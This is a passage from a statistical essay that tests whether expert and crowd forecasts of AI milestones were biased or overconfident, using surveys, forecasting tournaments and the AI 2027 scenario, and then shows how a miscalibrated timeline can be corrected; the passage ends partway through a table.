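Neither count differs significantly from the forecast, so neither supports early or late bias. But the 2019 check could not have detected early bias, because even zero arrivals would have been inside the interval. It would have detected late bias only if there had been at least five arrivals in a little over two years, three times the expected number. The 2016 check would have detected early bias only if AI had reached none of the milestones.

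The 2016 row is hard to reconcile with Levermore's result. Both apply to the start of 2022, but Zhang and colleagues counted 2 arrivals and expected about 4, while Levermore counted 10 and expected 9.

Part of the gap comes from how the survey answers were combined into a forecast. For outperforming humans at Atari games, the median stated date was 2026, but the combined curve from Zhang and colleagues reaches 50% in late 2033. For poker, the median was 2019, and the curve reaches 50% in mid-2021. An AI called Pluribus beat top poker players in July 2019, so the survey's poker forecast was either right or two years late, depending on the method.

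The rest comes from the outcomes. Levermore gave labs an extra year, and the graders disagreed about several milestones.

| Milestone from the 2016 survey | Zhang and colleagues | Levermore | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat humans at Atari games | Reached in 2020 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Group unseen objects into classes | Not counted | Reached | Reached in 2021 |
| Write simple Python code | Not counted | Reached | Reached in 2021 |
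| Make a new video of a scene from a different angle | Not counted | Reached | Reached in 2021, but open in a later table |
| Write a high-marks school essay | Not counted | Not reached | Reached in 2023 |

Zhang and colleagues resolved the Atari milestone using DeepMind's Agent57, which beat the standard human benchmark in March 2020. However, the milestone refers to professional players, and Levermore and Alexander both left it open. March 2020 was less than four years after the survey, and the forecast's 10% date was five years after it, so counting Agent57 adds a PIT value below 0.1, which suggests that the forecast was too late.

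Levermore left open whether ChatGPT's essays were good enough. If they were, his Brier score for the experts would worsen from 0.21 to about 0.24. That would be no better than his score for forecasts 1.2 times sooner, though those forecasts have not been rescored in the same way.

If Agent57 counts as meeting the Atari milestone, the 2019 respondents also forecast it too late. Their median was 2024, but Agent57 was announced five to six months after most of them answered. Their forecasts were earlier than the 2016 forecasts for 13 of the 18 shared milestones, even though the 2019 survey asked when milestones would be publicly achieved, a harder standard than the 2016 survey's feasibility. The median for doing well in the Putnam mathematics competition was 29.3 years earlier.

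These samples might be unrepresentative. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field, which would tend to produce early bias. Only about 20% of the researchers contacted in 2019 responded. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents had somewhat lower citation scores and more often worked in universities, but saw no worrying response bias. The milestone counts so far don't suggest excess optimism, but the test is too weak to rule it out.

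### The 2022 survey and ChatGPT

ESPAI repeated its questions in summer 2022 with 738 respondents, about 6% of whom had also answered in 2016. Alexander graded this round about a year later, and the result looked far worse. AI had reached nine milestones sooner than the median forecast and none later. Eight of the nine came before the dates by which respondents had put their chance at 10%.

The split of nine to none isn't evidence by itself, because the earliest median in the survey was 2024 and so no forecast could have looked too early by 2023. The number of milestones reached so soon is stronger evidence, but AI had reached three of the nine before the survey began (poker in 2019, and grouping objects and writing Python code in 2021). The 2022 respondents still gave medians of 2027 for poker and 2025 for the other two.

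Alexander considers whether those questions were misleading, since people may assume that a survey wouldn't ask about something that has already happened. He looks at five milestones that judges said ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts for these were 5, 4, 5, 10 and 9 years. The experts were badly wrong even about tasks that nobody had yet publicly done, so asking about past events can't explain all their errors.

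A count test should include only the milestones that AI had not reached before the survey. Removing the three it had already reached leaves 29, and AI reached six of those within the year (the five from ChatGPT and the school essay). Alexander doesn't list the experts' one-year probabilities, but 10% per milestone would be generous, since most of the medians were five or more years away. At 10% each, the experts would have expected AI to reach 2.9 milestones in the year, and the chance of six or more would be about 6%. At 5% each, that chance would be 0.3%.

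This supports late bias, but the p-values overstate the evidence because five of the six arrivals came from one product. If a single advance in language models explains all five, the effective sample size is closer to two than to six. Alexander's lists are also inconsistent, since he counts video generation and speech transcription as reached in the list for 2016 but leaves both open in the list for 2022.

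The early arrivals could reflect either overconfidence or late bias, a tendency to forecast dates that are too late. Overconfidence would also produce arrivals much later than forecast, but those can't appear for years. Late bias is the simpler explanation for now, because every known large error is in the same direction.

Alexander suspects that researchers did so much worse in 2022 than in 2016 because people answer with a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year it is. He cites Platt's law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI tend to put it about 30 years after the forecast is made. In both surveys, respondents put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten, and hard ones around fifty.

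The forecasts partly fit this explanation. The median date for the typical milestone moved by three years between the surveys. It would have moved by six if respondents had placed milestones the same number of years away as before, and not at all if they had kept their old dates. Some of the apparent calibration in 2016 may therefore have been luck, because habitual answers of five to ten years suited language tasks that AI completed around 2022, but much the same answers six years later were far too late.

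### The 2023 and 2024 surveys

The 2023 round had nearly four times as many respondents as the 2022 one. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), its questions were nearly identical to the earlier ones. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of what researchers believed, but it adds few independent outcomes, because most of the 2023 forecasts are tested against the same arrival dates as the 2022 ones.

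The combined forecast for HLMI was 13 years earlier in the second round than in the first, and the one for full automation of labour was 48 years earlier. This suggests that recent progress had surprised researchers, but the forecasts can't be tested for accuracy because neither event has happened yet.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the next round, from December 2024, which had a much larger error on one milestone. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the question was when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median date was about 2054. In September 2026, nearly three decades before that date, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium problem, found by its AI agents.

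The median alone shows only that the PIT value is below 0.5. The exact value depends on how much probability the experts gave to the first two years. An exponential curve with a median of 2054 gives a PIT value of about 0.04, or a normal score of −1.7. The value would be lower if the curve had less probability in the early years, and could be higher if a few respondents expected a breakthrough almost immediately. Under most plausible curves, though, the forecast was far too late.

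The milestone's exact wording matters less here than it did for Atari or the school essay. If a less famous open problem also qualified, AI may have reached the milestone before September 2026, so the forecast would be too late by even more. Requiring several solved problems wouldn't make the forecast much more accurate either. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October.

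This is strong evidence against that forecast but weak evidence about the survey as a whole. A Millennium problem solved by AI attracts attention, while a less dramatic milestone that stayed open would not. One PIT value, chosen after the event, can't establish a general late bias or separate bias from overconfidence. A fair check would count every milestone on the 2024 questionnaire at a fixed date, including the ones still open.

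### Different errors in different subjects

The mathematics result fits a pattern in earlier rounds. In 2016, the median forecast was 2066 for proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals and 2051 for matching the best Putnam competitors. By 2022, researchers had moved these dates to 2037 and 2027. The Navier–Stokes proof seems to meet any reasonable version of the first milestone. It arrived close to the 2016 survey's 10% date of mid-2026, so the 2016 median was much too late, but researchers had given about a 10% chance to a result this early.

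Physical tasks and games, by contrast, have often taken longer than the median forecast. The 2016 median for folding laundry was late 2021, and for beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds it was about 2020. AI had reached neither milestone when Alexander checked in 2023. Angry Birds was also the only milestone for which he found the 2016 experts outside their stated range, since they had been 90% sure that AI would reach it by then. In 2022, researchers again expected it to be the first milestone AI would reach.

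In early 2023, Levermore noticed that AI had progressed faster than the 2016 forecasts in text generation and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The balanced total of ten arrivals against nine may therefore hide forecast dates that were too late for some subjects and too early for others, a mix that can produce a U-shaped PIT histogram. Moving all the dates in one direction would improve one group of forecasts and worsen the other.

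The evidence for separate biases is still limited, because Levermore described the groups after seeing which milestones had arrived. The same 2016 forecasts now allow a better check, because 28 of the 32 median dates had passed by mid-2026, ten years after the survey, compared with eight at Levermore's 5.5-year point. Interpolating between the stated dates gives about 19 expected arrivals by mid-2026. An analyst could test whether the errors in language and robotics have continued in the same directions by keeping Levermore's groups, applying one rule for feasibility throughout and counting the open milestones too.

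## Results for forecasting tournaments and expert panels

Forecasting tournaments avoid some of the problems with surveys of AI researchers. They often ask for a number on a fixed date, such as the best benchmark score at the end of a year, so the question resolves on schedule whether progress is fast or slow. A result above the forecast means that progress came earlier than forecasters predicted.

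### Opposite biases in the Metaculus forecasts

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus, and in 2023 it published an analysis of them. The 111 questions had horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. For each resolved question, the analysis calculated the PIT value from Metaculus's combined distribution at the time the question closed. It reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so a high value always meant that progress was faster than forecast.

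A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on all 69 questions together did not reject uniformity. This result is informative because if every forecast had been off by half a standard deviation in the same direction, the largest gap from uniformity would have been around 0.20, above the 5% critical value of about 0.16.

The result changed when the analysis split the questions by subject.

| Subject | Typical question | Result |
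|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine learning test | Progress underestimated (late forecasts) |
| Compute | Chip performance per dollar, or total power of the top 500 supercomputers | Progress overestimated (early forecasts) |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield | Progress overestimated (early forecasts) |
| Economics | Market value of technology companies | Slightly overestimated, but consistent with no bias |

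The 95% confidence interval for the average benchmark PIT value did not overlap with the intervals for compute or publications, and barely overlapped with the one for economics. In a regression, PIT values for benchmarks differed from those for each of the other three subjects (p < 0.01). This is better evidence of separate biases than the language and robotics groups in the 2016 survey provide, because a question's subject doesn't depend on how the question turned out.

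The pooled test did not detect the biases because they were in opposite directions. If half the forecasts are late by half a standard deviation and the other half are early by the same amount, the largest gap is only 0.03, and more than 2,000 questions would be needed to reach the critical value. Even opposite errors of a full standard deviation leave a gap of 0.10, which is too small to detect with 69 questions.

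The early forecasts may have little to do with AI. According to the analysis, the top 500 supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month window may depend on conference deadlines. The benchmark result is more relevant to AI milestones, but most of these questions came due before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after. The same analysis found no evidence of bias on 34 resolved questions from an earlier Metaculus tournament, held in late 2019 and early 2020. There were too few questions to divide by subject.

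### Superforecasters and the Mathematical Olympiad

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran forecasting contests on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the results on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell in "the far right tail" of the forecasts. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts and Steinhardt's own were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

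The same difference between the groups appeared in a larger tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the XPT brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

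| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad question is the closest to a timeline forecast, because it asked for the year AI would win gold. The two probabilities are therefore roughly the groups' PIT values, 0.023 and 0.086. The milestone arrived far earlier than either group expected, though the experts had given it about a one-in-twelve chance of arriving that early. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got full marks in July 2026, so the gold wasn't a fluke.

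If each figure in the table is the probability of progress at least that fast, calibrated forecasts would average about 50%. Converted to normal scores, the superforecasters' four results average −1.40 and the experts' −0.75, where a negative score means the forecast put progress too late. If the four outcomes were independent, a test of the mean would give p-values of 0.005 for the superforecasters and 0.13 for the experts. But all four depended on the same improvements in language models. If the correlation between outcomes were 0.5, the p-values would rise to 0.08 and 0.34. The direction of the error is clear for these four questions, but four related results can't establish a lasting bias, especially for the experts.

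The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the errors. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

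The superforecasters were not worse overall. Across the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. An analyst who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the difference between the two groups on AI.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the 421 participants' answers. Most participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of experts. 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in ESPAI did.

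| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
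| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was too low on five of the seven questions. If each forecast were independently as likely to be too high as too low, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. Two of the five low forecasts, for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, were almost exactly right. The large errors went in both directions, with forecasts far too low for revenue and Cybench and far too high for public concern.

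The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was running, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The combined median was nearly perfect because these errors offset each other.

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of overestimated progress. o3 had already reached 71.7% by the time many respondents answered, and some argued that scores usually climb quickly from that level to near the maximum. On Cybench, several respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might make their models look dangerous. This was a mistake about reporting rather than AI capabilities, but it produces the same error in the forecast.

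Revenue was $30.4 billion, nearly twice the median forecast. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The combined total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, while revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. Applying the forecast growth to the correct starting figure gives $22 billion, still well below actual revenue.

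Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its models' risk ratings. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. If the forecasts were calibrated and the ratings independent, that would happen 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that respondents expected the increases later than they came. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before that forecast could be scored.

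### LEAP forecasts checked before their deadlines

The monthly LEAP panel had similar surprises in 2026. In its fourth wave, from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

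This benchmark is a noisy measure, though. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so AI capabilities had improved less than the scores suggest. The problems also change over time, and the forecasting question counts the best score on any set, so an unusually easy set can decide the result.

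METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take human experts. In LEAP's eighth wave, respondents forecast the longest tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' median would be too high only if no model beat that result by at least 18 minutes by the end of the year.

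In October 2026 Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, checked a set of forecasts from LEAP and elsewhere. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and most of the panel expected less. The best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it was 94% by September 2026. The 94% isn't strictly comparable with the forecast, because Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The 40% score came before that change, so it still shows that the forecasts predicted progress too late.

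Several other forecasts were too low:

- Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had $100 billion by July.
- Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem by December 2027, but OpenAI published its computer-checked Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026.

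Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. This ranking comes from one unusually fast period, which would make any group that expected fast progress look more accurate.

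Checking before the deadline also exaggerates the late bias. By May, a forecast for the end of 2026 can already have proved too low, but it can't prove too high until the year is over. Wu, Lu and colleagues' *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) has a similar problem, because it found that AI models dated scientific advances too late on average, but every advance had already happened. The size of the LEAP misses is better evidence than their number, because outcomes would rarely exceed a calibrated panel's median full-year forecast within weeks.

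People who make bold public predictions can make the opposite error. *2025 in AI predictions* collected notable predictions about 2025 and found that most overestimated AI. It warns that people who make such predictions are more likely than others to expect impressive progress.

### AI 2027 and the difference between a mode and a median

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. It contains many dated predictions so that it could be checked later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated how fast each predicted quantity was moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 50% means that something the scenario expected to take one year would take two.

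In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress was running at about 65% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario. By July, new data had raised its preliminary estimate to about 75%. The pace varied widely between metrics. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario had it at 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the project's model, but at only 66% of the pace in the originally published graph, which contained an error.

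The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first. Averaging the individual predictions instead raises the February result from 65% to 75%, and taking their median raises it to 84%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gave a range of roughly 70% to 90%, but it dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Since progress on SWE-bench was among the slow results, the change in the list of predictions may account for part of the apparent acceleration.

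A pace of 75% looks like early bias, because everything takes a third longer than in the scenario. But AI 2027 describes the authors' modal future, meaning the one they considered most likely, and it gives no probability distribution. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its most likely date comes before its median. For a lognormal wait,

mode = median × exp(−τ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the log waiting time. If τ is 0.54, the median wait is a third longer than the most likely one. That value corresponds to an 80% interval from half the median to twice the median, which is hardly an extreme amount of uncertainty. Authors with such distributions could publish a scenario that ran a third too fast and still have perfectly centred forecasts.

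Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder, the scenario's first coding milestone, was 2030, three years later than the scenario's date of 2027. The pace estimates are useful for tracking the scenario, but they don't give a PIT value for anyone's timeline.

### Evidence on width

A forecast that predicts events too late can still have a distribution of the right width, and most of these results don't test the width. The AI Digest survey is an exception because it invited respondents to add 80% intervals.

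| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |

The share of intervals that contained the true answer averaged 77% across the seven questions, close to the intended 80%. The uncertainty is large because the 906 intervals were tested against only seven outcomes. Treating each question as a single observation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 87%. Moderate overconfidence is still possible, but this range rules out the severe overconfidence found in many of the experiments described earlier, where 90% intervals contained the truth less than half the time.

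Revenue has the lowest hit rate and one of the worst medians, so its misses probably reflect forecasts that were too low as much as intervals that were too narrow. On each question, fewer than 40% of respondents gave a valid interval, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing its analysis, which may have changed the hit rate for that question.

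Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher, found much worse overconfidence among readers of his website. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) posed roughly 30 questions about 2027 and 2030, half of which asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (Carlini, 2025) examined the answers before any questions had resolved. One question asked what share of human participants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. On that question, readers' ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall inside more than half of them.

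Unusually, this test can be run without knowing the outcome. A panel's hit rate on a question can't be higher than the largest share of its ranges that contain the same value. If 90% ranges are calibrated, about nine in ten should contain the answer on average over many questions, so on a typical question at least nine in ten must overlap somewhere. Carlini reports that the overconfidence was consistent across the questions, but gives the limit of one half only for the programming contest. He thought the better-calibrated answers included those on whether the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would remain dominant.

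The questions may explain part of the contrast with the AI Digest survey. AI Digest gave people the current level of each quantity and asked for forecasts one year ahead, while Carlini asked for forecasts two to five years ahead. Some of his readers also seemed out of date, giving ranges that ended below the top half of human programmers, a level he thought existing models had probably already reached.

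Carlini planned to email respondents every January from 2026 to 2030 about how their forecasts had held up, and to begin resolving clear cases in 2026. Those results would show whether the forecasts that missed were too high or too low. The overlap can't show that, because two groups with narrow ranges can disagree without revealing the direction of either group's error.

The Metaculus results are mixed. When a forecast in the Open Philanthropy tournament was too optimistic, the true value fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. With calibrated forecasts, it would fall in the second range four times as often as in the first. If the forecasts were normal and correctly centred, the real errors would have to be at least 1.9 times as large as stated to produce this pattern. Some of the pattern must come from the early bias on compute and publications, so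 the forecasts were probably less overconfident than this figure suggests. The pooled Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can't settle whether they were overconfident, because it is weak at detecting overconfidence with so few questions.

Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts show no sign of overconfidence. In the tournament from 2019 and 2020, they were if anything too cautious. Events given a 70% chance happened an estimated 85% or so of the time, though the confidence interval just included perfect calibration. *Exploring Metaculus’s AI track record* examined 64 yes-or-no AI questions from the wider site and found a Brier score of 0.207. It concluded that there were too few questions to call the forecasts badly calibrated. Neither result tests the tails of a distribution over dates, where overconfidence would matter most for timelines.

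Todd's own forecasts provide almost no evidence about whether his intervals were too narrow or too wide. Three of the five results fell inside the intervals, and the other two fell outside because progress was faster than expected. LEAP usually asks for the 25th and 75th percentiles, and a calibrated forecaster's intervals at those percentiles would contain two or three results out of five.

### Which records permit a formal test

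| Record | Form of forecast | What an analyst can test |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, Open Philanthropy questions | Full distributions, 69 resolved | Bias overall and by subject; width with less power |
| XPT | Probabilities of four AI outcomes | Bias, but weakly because the outcomes are related |
| AI Digest | Medians and 80% intervals, seven numerical results | Bias by sign test; width by hit rate |
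| LEAP | Usually quartiles or probabilities | Both, once all questions with the same deadline have resolved |
| Todd | Selected forecasts | Nothing formal; counts misses |
| AI 2027 | One scenario | Nothing formal; measures pace |
| Carlini | Probabilities and 90% ranges, unscored | An upper limit on the hit rate |

The Metaculus tournament is the only one with both full forecast distributions and a reasonably large number of outcomes. However, its questions share causes (several count papers in related subfields, for example), so the 69 outcomes provide less evidence than 69 independent ones would.

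LEAP should soon allow a better test than the early checks, because many of its forecasts come due at the end of 2026. An analyst could take every question with that deadline, including the less interesting ones, and count how many results exceeded the panel's median. With 30 independent questions, at least 21 results would have to fall on the same side of the median to reject calibration at the 5% level. The analyst could also use the quartiles to check whether the middle half of the distributions was too narrow or too wide.

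## Correcting a miscalibrated timeline, and whether the correction applies to AGI

An analyst who has tested an expert's past forecasts can use the results to adjust the next one. This adjustment, known as recalibration, shifts the forecast by the average of the expert's normal scores, μ, and stretches it by their standard deviation, σ. If the next forecast has the same faults, its score will come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ instead of 0 and 1. The corrected probability of arrival by date t is then

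F*(t) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(F(t)) − μ) / σ),

where F is the distribution the expert gave. For a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, the formula moves the mean to m + μs and multiplies the standard deviation by σ. For a lognormal forecast, it does the same to the logarithm of the wait.

The invented expert's ten scores gave μ = 0.60 and σ = 1.36. Suppose the expert's next forecast is centred on the start of 2030 with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. The full correction moves the centre to mid-2031 and raises the standard deviation to 3.4 years. The 80% interval changes from 2026.8–2033.2 to 2027.1–2035.9. The start of the interval hardly moves because the shift makes it later and the stretch makes it earlier. Both the shift and the stretch make the end later.

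### Why ten outcomes justify only a partial correction

The 95% confidence interval for this expert's mean bias ran from −0.4 to 1.6, so much of the 0.60 could be luck. A Bayesian analyst combines the estimate with a prior, a distribution describing what biases seemed plausible before seeing the record. Suppose the prior says that experts' mean biases vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and so a variance of 0.25. The sampling variance of the expert's average score is about 1.84/10 = 0.18. The best estimate of the bias multiplies the observed average by

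0.25 / (0.25 + 0.18) = 0.58,

which gives a shift of 0.35 instead of 0.60.

The table shows the expected squared error in the bias that remains after each kind of correction, assuming the prior is right. In the last column, the milestones have an assumed correlation of 0.3.

| Correction | Independent milestones | Correlated milestones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Full | 0.18 | 0.97 |
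| Partial | 0.11 | 0.20 |

If the milestones are independent, the full correction is slightly better than no correction, and the partial correction is better than both. The full correction is far worse than no correction if the milestones are correlated. The partial shift falls to 0.12 in that case because correlation makes the average less reliable.

The estimated spread should be combined with a prior in the same way. If the prior counts as much as ten earlier results from a calibrated expert, the estimated variance is (10 × 1 + 9 × 1.84)/19 = 1.40, and the stretch falls from 1.36 to 1.18. But a prior that assumes calibration may be wrong, since about three quarters of the experts in Cooke's 49 studies failed a calibration test. If the prior instead assumes that real errors are typically 1.5 times the stated size, the estimated stretch is 1.43, higher than the 1.36 from the expert's own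 record.

### Learning the prior from other experts

Clemen and Lichtendahl built a model that estimates this kind of prior from data. It corrects an expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, L, R and U, with three multipliers:

- R* = βR
- L* = R* − α₁(R − L)
- U* = R* + α₂(U − R)

A β below 1 means the expert's medians are too high. An α₁ or α₂ above 1 means the lower or upper tail, respectively, is too short. The model treats the multipliers as fixed traits of the expert and estimates them from past forecasts and outcomes.

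In the simpler version, the prior is vague, so the expert's own record determines almost all of the correction. The correction was very large for the specialist who had estimated 26 yearly counts of objects put into orbit. The model changed the specialist's percentiles for the following year from 572 to 2, from 712 to 335, and from 865 to 1,490.

The second version is hierarchical. It assumes that each expert's multipliers come from a common population, and uses the records of all seven experts in the study to estimate that population. The estimated multipliers for an expert with a short or erratic record are therefore pulled towards those of the group. The specialist's corrected percentiles became 0, 374 and 1,418, a slightly narrower range than before.

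The hierarchical model can also correct the forecasts of an expert who has no track record. If a new expert from the same population gave percentiles of 400, 450 and 500, the model would change them to 38, 417 and 1,202. The median barely moves, but the interval becomes more than eleven times as wide. Under the model, there is a 94% chance that a new expert's upper tail is too short.

That figure is probably too high. All seven experts estimated the same 26 counts, and the model treats their errors as independent given their multipliers, so a surprise that all seven shared could count seven times.

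### Widening a forecast only once

Recalibration can fail if the expert expects it. An expert who knows that the analyst will double every interval, for instance, can halve them first. Clemen and Lichtendahl cite the statistician Leonard Savage, who warned in 1971 that an expert who suspects such adjustments may end up with the analyst "on the escalator to perdition". Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong counterargument, but believe most experts would prefer to be calibrated.

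The problem can also arise innocently, when forecasters have read about overconfidence and widened their own ranges. In experiments that Alpert and Raiffa reported in 1969, people's 50% ranges contained the truth only about a third of the time. If errors are normally distributed, a range with a 33% hit rate extends 0.43 standard deviations each side of the centre, and a true 50% range extends 0.67, so stretching the ranges by 0.67/0.43, or about 1.56, would correct them. But a forecaster who has already done this is calibrated, and if an analyst stretches the ranges again, they will contain the truth 71% of the time instead of 50%.

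One way to avoid this is to start from the uncorrected range and widen it openly:

1. Make a best guess.
2. Choose bounds that seem reasonable, without trying to hit a particular probability.
3. Stretch the range by about 1.5 to get a 50% range, using logarithms if the quantity must be positive.
4. Stretch the 50% range by 3 to get a 95% range.

Suppose a forecaster expects a milestone in four years and thinks two to eight years is reasonable. Each bound is a factor of 2 from the centre. Raising that factor to the power 1.5 gives 2.8, so the 50% range runs from 1.4 to 11.3 years. Because the stretching is done on a log scale, the 95% range would be much wider, from about two months to 90 years.

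People seem to give about the same range whatever probability they are asked for. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes an experiment in which software developers gave equally wide ranges for their time estimates whether the requested confidence was 50%, 75% or 90%. This supports treating a forecaster's first range as a starting point to be adjusted. The factor of 1.5 is less certain, because it assumes that the forecaster is as overconfident as the people in the 1969 experiments.

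The AI Digest respondents were close to calibrated. Their 80% intervals contained the result 77% of the time. If their errors were normally distributed and centred on zero, the intervals needed stretching by a factor of only about 1.07, and stretching them by 1.56 would have made their "80%" intervals contain the result about 94% of the time. Forecasters in a three-year geopolitical tournament were also only about three percentage points overconfident, and training and teamwork reduced that to one.

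Some people remain overconfident despite experience. *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* points out that repeated errors should make people less certain, yet excessive certainty persists. Clemen and Lichtendahl mention five studies of training people to estimate numerical ranges, in which overconfidence fell but never disappeared.

Briefing experts before they answer can also widen their ranges. In a pilot study of technology forecasting, people who received briefings on policy, economic and social influences gave wider ranges than people who received no help. Those wider ranges may still be miscalibrated, but an analyst shouldn't apply a stretch factor derived from forecasts made without briefings to forecasts made with them.

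### A correction to LEAP's AGI forecast

In LEAP's eighth wave, from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports conditional quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065. The overall probabilities by those years are therefore 20%, 40% and 60%, and an analyst can apply the recalibration formula directly to them without fitting a curve. (They combine the medians of separate answers, so they may not match any one expert's view.)

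The table uses a stretch of 1.2 and a shift of 0.35 standard deviations, close to the values in the partial correction for the invented expert. Nobody has estimated these numbers for LEAP's panel, so the results are only illustrative.

| Assumed fault | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
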